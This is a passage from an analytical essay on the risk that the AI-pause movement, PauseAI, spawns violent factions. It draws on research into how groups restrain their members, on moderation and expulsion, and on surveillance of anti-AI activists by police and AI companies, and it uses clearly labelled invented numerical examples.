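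Belgioioso's data on mass campaigns are a better guide to how often peaceful movements turn violent, because she didn't select the campaigns for violence. Her figure of 15 percent for non-violent campaigns may well be too high for a movement like PauseAI, which isn't trying to overthrow a government.

PauseAI is only three and a half years old, so the absence of a violent faction so far is not much reassurance. The Red Brigades took six years to commit a planned murder, Earth First! was 12 years old when the ELF split from it, and 20 years passed between *Roe v. Wade* and the first murder of a doctor. If 15 percent of movements like PauseAI produced a violent faction within ten years, and the risk were the same every year, about 94 percent would have no such faction after three and a half years. If the figure were 60 percent, about 73 percent would still have none. PauseAI's record so far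 is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

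## How groups restrain their members, and what outside pressure does

PauseAI's record is short, so the rules and habits that members of other groups have used to restrain one another are a better guide to what might keep it peaceful and how it might fail to stay that way.

### Five kinds of internal brake

Even groups that use violence usually use less than they could. In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) use the term "internal brakes" for the ways members limit one another's violence. They collected examples from three very different cases, chosen for that contrast: British jihadists and their contacts abroad, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s. They sorted the examples into five kinds according to the reasoning behind each. The last column of the table below adds the nearest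 equivalent among campaigners against AI.

| Kind of brake | Reasoning | Example | Equivalent in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Violence won't work, or costs too much | The British National Party (BNP) moved away from street fighting, partly because its activists thought anti-fascists would beat them | Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that attacks can't stop AI |
| Moral | Violence is wrong, or wrong against these people | In 2013 al-Qaeda's leader issued guidelines naming groups of people whom fighters should not attack | PauseAI's statement that the attacks on Sam Altman were "morally wrong" |
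| Self-image | We aren't the kind of people who do that | After an arson attack on a pub, an animal liberation support group withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial | Stop AI's description of itself as non-violent |
| View of opponents | Opponents aren't all alike, and some could be won over | Some far-right activists had a crisis of conscience after attacking left-wing newspaper sellers instead of anti-fascist fighters | PauseAI's rule against personal attacks |
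| Organisational | The group's structure makes restraint easier | Moderates used *Arkangel*, a magazine founded by more radical animal liberationists, to criticise violent tactics | Codes of conduct and moderated forums |

The pause groups have all five kinds of brake, but counting brakes doesn't show how safe a group is. Busher and colleagues set out to describe the brakes, not to measure how well they work, and they warn against using the list as a checklist. Frequent appeals for restraint may mean that members are unlikely to turn violent, or that some are seriously considering it. In the pub case, no similar attack followed, but there may not have been another one to prevent.

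### How the brakes fail

Rules that forbid violence only under certain conditions are especially fragile. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) found in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* that leaders often describe violence as a last resort, or as acceptable only in self-defence, and then argue that the time hasn't come. This keeps impatient members in the group, but to win support for violence, those members only have to persuade others that the time has come.

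Daniel Moreno-Gama's remark about exhausting all peaceful means was a conditional rule of this kind. PauseAI's rule has no such condition, but a member can privately add one. A movement that constantly says time is running out makes it easier for that member to decide that the condition has been met. Organisers could address this by saying that violence would be wrong even if every petition failed.

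Militants also argue their way around restraints on violence. Some animal liberationists said that intimidation wasn't violence. Others thought their colleagues admired Gandhi too much and offered the suffragettes, some of whom used violence, as a better example. Leaders can do little to counter such arguments if they lack members' respect or if members can easily join a rival group. The British National Party's leaders rarely enforced their code of conduct strictly, because they feared losing activists.

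Groups can also restrain members by giving them a way to back out without looking like cowards. Busher and colleagues point out that many people in violent groups are afraid or have doubts but feel unable to admit it. If the group praises discipline and mercy, a doubter can step back and still seem loyal. American programmes against gang violence have used the same idea. A respected job in a lawful campaign might offer a similar way out to someone frightened by AI who has told friends he is ready to use violence.

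People can also hold back at the last moment. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leading member of an American far-right group, was about to bomb a church in Kansas City whose congregation was largely gay. He looked around and gave up the plan because he began to see the worshippers as people like himself, not because of his group's norms. This suggests that meeting an AI company's staff face to face could restrain someone when a rule wouldn't, although nobody has tested this.

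Groups often restrain their members just after an attack. Animal liberationists filled their magazines with disgust after bombings in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, and nobody in the movement used such devices again. The extreme right disowned David Copeland after his nail bombs in London in 1999, and no similar attack followed. Busher and colleagues think these reactions may affect whether others copy an attack. The Copeland case is poor evidence of this, since he acted alone, police caught him, and such attacks were rare anyway. But a movement loses almost nothing by condemning an attack, and the murders of American abortion doctors showed how dangerous open praise for an attacker can be. PauseAI's quick condemnation of the April attack was therefore sensible, even if it was also good public relations.

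### Training people to stay calm

Movements that expect confrontation often train for it. Before the 1960 sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in Nashville, the minister James Lawson ran workshops in which students practised staying calm while others insulted and shoved them. In the early 1980s, British activists in the Animal Liberation Leagues also trained for confrontation, because they had begun to replace secret night raids on laboratories with mass daylight invasions, which involved much less damage and theft.

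Nonviolence training is useful for a sit-in, where one punch can start a fight. It probably does much less to stop a lone attacker, because he is unlikely to attend and his problem is seldom that he can't keep calm in a crowd. Its main benefit to a pause group may be that an afternoon of role-play, unlike an online sign-up form, lets organisers meet new volunteers and notice anyone who seems to want a fight.

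### What happens to people who are removed

The BNP's break with Combat 18 suggests that expelling violent members can backfire. The party had set up Combat 18 to protect its meetings from anti-fascists, but the group's violence became embarrassing once the party began to take elections seriously. The BNP won a council seat in east London in 1993 and banned its members from belonging to Combat 18. According to Busher and colleagues, the ban removed whatever influence moderates had over the group, which became more violent. The group then directed much of that violence at rivals inside the movement, and it fell apart after a feud that ended in murder.

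The BNP may still have been right to expel them. Combat 18 might have become more violent anyway, and its members would have kept attracting recruits inside the party. Expulsion protects the people who remain and shows them clearly where the limit is. But it increases the risk to everyone else, because the removed person now spends his time with people who object less to violence, or alone.

Online moderation involves a similar trade-off. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that after Reddit closed two hateful forums, many of their users left the site, and those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other communities that moved to new websites after Reddit acted against them. Both shrank, but in one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the people who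 moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

So moderation seems to reduce the number of people who see extreme posts, but it may make a smaller group worse. Neither study measured violence. Both studies covered whole communities, whose members still had each other's company, whereas a person banned from PauseAI's server leaves alone.

Organisers can ban someone from a forum without cutting off all contact. A moderator who bans a frightened person could ask a named volunteer to ring him the following week, as Stop AI's members tried to do for a few days with Sam Kirchner. This wouldn't suit every case, because volunteers aren't psychiatrists and shouldn't have to befriend a man who has assaulted a colleague. Whether or not he is banned, the police need to know if he mentions a target or a weapon.

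### A conveyor belt or a firewall?

The dispute about PauseAI has run longest in another form, over Islamist groups that don't use violence themselves. In her 2005 essay *Fighting the War of Ideas*, the analyst Zeyno Baran called Hizb ut-Tahrir, which wants a single Islamic state, a "conveyor belt for terrorists". Baran argued that the group teaches people a radical ideology and that more extreme organisations then recruit them, although it isn't a terrorist organisation itself. Her argument resembles Nirit Weiss-Blatt's about AI, since both attribute the harm to a belief that a group spreads while forbidding violence.

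In *Islam Divided Between Salafi-jihad and the Ikhwan* (2010), the political scientist Marc Lynch considered the opposite possibility, that the Muslim Brotherhood might act as a "firewall" by drawing in religious young people who would otherwise join al-Qaeda and keeping them in an organisation that opposes it. Lynch thought both descriptions contained some truth. The Brotherhood competed with al-Qaeda for recruits and argued against its ideas, but it also made society more Islamist. He concluded that governments should let the Brotherhood fight its own battles against extremists, without sponsoring it or mistaking it for a liberal organisation.

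From 2002 Robert Lambert led the Metropolitan Police's Muslim Contact Unit, which worked with conservative Muslims and Islamists in London. He argued that they had the religious knowledge and local credibility to challenge al-Qaeda's supporters, and that moderate Muslims and the police did not. His best-known example is the Finsbury Park mosque, a base for the extremist preacher Abu Hamza. In 2005 a group of Muslims that included Islamists took control of it from Hamza's followers, with police support.

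Lambert's account is valuable because he was there, but that also means he isn't a neutral judge. Nobody can compare London with a similar city that had no such unit. In 2011 the British government moved away from partnerships of this kind, arguing that public bodies shouldn't support groups that oppose democratic values. That year activists also revealed that Lambert had spent part of the 1980s undercover in the animal liberation movement, which must have made some of his former partners wonder what the police had really wanted from them.

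Some evidence for the firewall view comes from Hizb ut-Tahrir itself. Busher and colleagues describe how its leaders in Uzbekistan resisted pressure to approve violence. The leaders argued that no suitable religious authority had permitted it, and that they were imitating a phase of the Prophet Muhammad's life in which violence was allowed only to defend Muslim lands. This gave their followers a religious reason to be patient, but a conditional one, since somebody could later claim that the phase had ended.

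### Al-Muhajiroun

This is roughly what happened to al-Muhajiroun, a British network founded in 1996 by a former leader of Hizb ut-Tahrir. Its activists preached in the street and held provocative demonstrations. Many accepted a "covenant of security", the idea that Muslims living safely in Britain may not attack it. But the network praised violence elsewhere, and advertised a conference about the 11 September hijackers called "The Magnificent 19". According to Busher and colleagues, the network had long restrained itself because it was concerned about losing its freedom to preach. After Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014, members decided that supporting the caliphate mattered more.

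Michael Kenney, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed and observed activists in the al-Muhajiroun network for *The Islamic State in Britain* (2018). Most of them protested, preached and argued, and only a minority turned to violence. Many eventually drifted away because of exhaustion, disappointment or family life.

Yet that minority was large compared with the number of British terrorists from other sources. Hannah Stuart's 2017 study *Islamist Terrorism*, for the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, linked about a quarter of Islamist terrorism offences in Britain between 1998 and 2015 to people with ties to al-Muhajiroun. One of the two men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013 had attended its protests, and the leader of the 2017 London Bridge attack had belonged to its circle.

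Both findings can be true, but they don't settle whether the network led people into terrorism. Suppose 3,000 people had passed through it and 60 of them had committed a terrorist offence, as had 180 other people in Britain.

| Group | People | Offenders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Muhajiroun | 3,000 | 60 | 1 in 50 |
| Other Muslims in Britain | 1,000,000 | 180 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| Only those others who already held similar views | 9,000 | 180 | 1 in 50 |

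In this invented example, 98 percent of the network's activists never committed an offence. They were about 110 times as likely to commit one as other Muslims, but no more likely than people who shared their views and stayed outside the network. Critics of such a group tend to cite the comparison with other Muslims, while its defenders tend to cite the comparison with outsiders who share its views. Settling the dispute would require a count of the radicals who never joined, which nobody has.

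The most important difference between the pause groups and al-Muhajiroun is that the pause groups condemn attacks wherever they happen and don't celebrate attackers. Al-Muhajiroun's rule was mostly about where violence was allowed. If even that rule held most activists back, an unconditional one might work better. But defenders of PauseAI can't prove that the movement prevents violence by pointing out that nearly all its members are peaceful, because that was also true of al-Muhajiroun.

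### When repression works and when it backfires

Outside pressure affects the limits that groups set for themselves. When a government restricts lawful protest, Busher and colleagues expect moderates to lose some of their best arguments for restraint, while militants can claim that militant action is the only option left. Repression can also make activism so hard to sustain that a campaign collapses and violence falls. The animal liberation movement experienced both effects.

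The daylight invasions of laboratories ended in mass arrests and heavy sentences, which in effect punished activists for acting openly. Activists concluded that the penalties were too heavy, and the movement shifted back towards secret raids. Later, during a long campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, prosecutions frightened many activists. Some of them began to talk about needing public support, which gave others a dignified reason to become less militant.

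The difference may be that the second group still had a more peaceful tactic to adopt. Activists did not start killing people in either period, even when the police had closed off many forms of protest. The activists seem to have kept seeing themselves as people who protect life, despite considerable pressure.

Studies of armed conflicts mostly find that crackdowns don't reduce violence as intended. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte, 2009) examined six British actions between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a surge of troops in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of attacks, and overall the results were more consistent with crackdowns provoking violence than deterring it. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Erica Chenoweth, 2012) studied Israeli policy towards Palestinians from 1987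 to 2004. Conciliatory actions tended to be followed by fewer attacks, while repressive ones made no clear difference or were followed by more.

These results are hard to interpret because governments crack down when they expect trouble and make concessions when things look calmer. AI protesters are also very different from the IRA. The distinction between punishing people who use violence and punishing everyone who shares their cause applies best to AI protest. The first makes violence riskier, while the second makes lawful protest riskier too, which removes part of the reason to prefer it. The American law against clinic blockades falls between the two, and its effect on violence is still unclear.

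### "Anti-tech extremism" in police files

American agencies have begun to treat opposition to technology as a security problem. In May 2026, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. Analysts at the New York police's intelligence bureau predicted that within five years AI could cause enough upheaval that large protests might "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

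The category is very broad. The same analysts discussed the Zizians and warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after their trial. Their example was the belief that a godlike AI is imminent and that people must make sure it follows human morality. Many researchers at AI companies would agree with that, apart from the word "godlike", and some are paid to work on it. If analysts treat the belief as a sign of danger, they will have to look at thousands of harmless people.

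In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on a bulletin they obtained, which a Philadelphia fusion centre had sent to other agencies in December 2025. The centre's analysts thought violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, but admitted they had no specific information about plans in the area. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" (speech and protest protected by the US constitution) as an indicator of risk. Their examples of worrying posts included one from someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*.

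The analysts were right that violence was possible. Four months after their bulletin, somebody had shot at a councillor's house over a data centre, and Moreno-Gama, whose user name came from the same war in *Dune*, was under arrest. But treating references to *Dune* as a warning sign looks foolish, because millions of people have read the book or seen the films, and a reference could not have singled him out. Keeping a file on everyone who quotes the novel is therefore not useful, though a general warning can be if it leads a councillor to install a camera.

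The political setting adds to the risk of abuse. WIRED links the reports to a presidential memorandum telling the Department of Justice to target people with "anti-American" or "anti-capitalism" beliefs. Lubrano objects to the government's focus on left-wing terrorism because anti-technology violence comes from several ideologies, and agencies that look mainly at the left will miss some of it.

### What Anthropic was reported to be building

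AI companies also do their own monitoring. On 9 September 2026, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to keep watch on activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied on job advertisements and on a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. The evidence concerns several quite different activities:

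- **Following protests.** One manager described how Samdesk, a company that detects risks for its clients, had warned Anthropic about an hour in advance that protesters had moved their event forward. Staff sent an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.
- **Tracking individuals.** Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can notice people who are becoming more dangerous.
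- **Reporting users.** The company told police about a man who had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights".
- **Hiring investigators.** An advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the global threats to assess, alongside terrorism and crime.

Boguslaw's own term for this approach is "pre-crime". A security manager said on the podcast that the goal was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative". Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish article published three days later, reports that the company rejects the claims.

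The published evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests and assesses people who seem threatening, but not that it has a system for predicting which activists will commit crimes or that it tries to stop lawful demonstrations. Driving an executive to a side door doesn't interfere with anyone's right to protest. The job advertisement is more troubling because it lists protesters alongside terrorists, and someone hired to investigate threats may treat protesters as threats too.

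The man with the alleged rifle shows how difficult these decisions are. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* relays The San Francisco Standard's finding that Anthropic told police he was going to kill everyone at the company but didn't give them the conversations. Police didn't arrest or charge him, and he told the newspaper he had been joking. Without the conversations, officers couldn't easily judge whether he was dangerous or clear him if he wasn't. But users would have good reason to worry about a company that hands over private conversations whenever it feels threatened.

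Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because the company could be liable if it kept quiet and somebody died. He also expects AI companies to report more innocent people as the public comes to hate the companies.

The information could soon be shared more widely. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a campaign to have AI officially designated as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would make it easier for companies and federal agencies to exchange information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI deserves the same protection because so many essential services now depend on it. Boguslaw's unnamed sources think the designation would mainly increase surveillance of individual critics. Nobody can know that in advance, but that outcome would be easier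 to rule out if the designation came with a ban on sharing information about lawful protest.

### The case for monitoring

Companies have good reasons to watch for threats, as the allegations against Moreno-Gama and Kirchner show. Most lone attackers reveal something beforehand, and a company that receives the same man's angry messages for six months may be the only one able to see them escalate. Boguslaw quotes the Journal's finding that Anthropic was already tracking "several individuals" involved in incidents it reported to police. This is some evidence that the tracking finds the right people, but it would be stronger if the company also said how many of the people it tracks never do anything.

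Monitoring could still do harm if it kept frightened people away from groups that restrain them. An invented example shows how large that effect would have to be. Suppose ten attacks a year would happen if no movement restrained anybody. A movement that reaches 40 percent of the would-be attackers and halves their risk reduces that to eight. If monitoring then stops one attack in ten, it would increase the total only if it also cut the movement's reach from 40 percent to below about 22 percent.

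| Situation | Share of would-be attackers reached | Attacks attempted | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Monitoring, nobody leaves | 40% | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Monitoring drives away a quarter of those reached | 30% | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring drives away half of those reached | 20% | 9.0 | 8.1 |

With these numbers, monitoring reduces violence unless it drives away nearly half of the dangerous people the movement reaches. But the people most likely to leave for fear of surveillance are probably the suspicious and isolated ones, who matter most here. If the movement has little calming effect to begin with, driving people away from it does little harm.

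So far, monitoring hasn't visibly reduced support for the movement. PauseAI's surge in Britain came in the same month as the report on Anthropic, and its largest rally followed two months later. But total numbers don't show how monitoring affects the few people on the movement's fringe, and British supporters may not worry much about American police files.

The table also suggests that a security team that looks only for threats, weapons, and visits to somebody's home would probably stop almost as many attacks as one that also monitors people because of their opinions, and would give ordinary members much less reason to leave. Abrams likewise wants intelligence agencies to limit themselves to real signs of violent intent, and warns that wider surveillance would seem to confirm what anti-technology extremists already believe. If an AI company compiled files on its critics, the anarchist cells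 that already attack data centres could easily use that to recruit.

### Talking to lawful critics

Lubrano recommends better research on anti-technology violence, engagement with peaceful critics, and stronger protection for infrastructure and people. He tells companies to adopt threat assessment and improve security for their staff, but he objects to treating people with legitimate worries as criminals or deluded technophobes. At an event reported by The National, he said people harmed by progress "have all the rights to be involved in shaping it".

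Concessions made after an attack may teach people that attacks work, but Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argued that regulation isn't necessarily a concession to the attackers' grievance, and criticised technology executives for often treating it as one. He is right when a policy has its own justification and wide public support, as a study of a data centre's water use does. Refusing such a study because somebody fired a gun would let the gunman decide policy, and so would agreeing to it for that reason. But a government that ignored petitions for three years and then acted a week after a firebombing would suggest that violence works, even if the new law were a good one, so it is safer to respond while protest is peaceful.

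Listening alone may not achieve much either. Abrams cites an Anthropic survey in which only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People with so little trust are unlikely to be satisfied by a meeting that changes nothing, and the earlier studies of elections and marches suggest that influence over policy matters more than a chance to complain.

Engagement also helps security teams. Organisers are more likely to warn a company about a member, as Stop AI did about Kirchner, if they know someone there and trust the company to use the information to prevent an attack rather than to build a case against the group.
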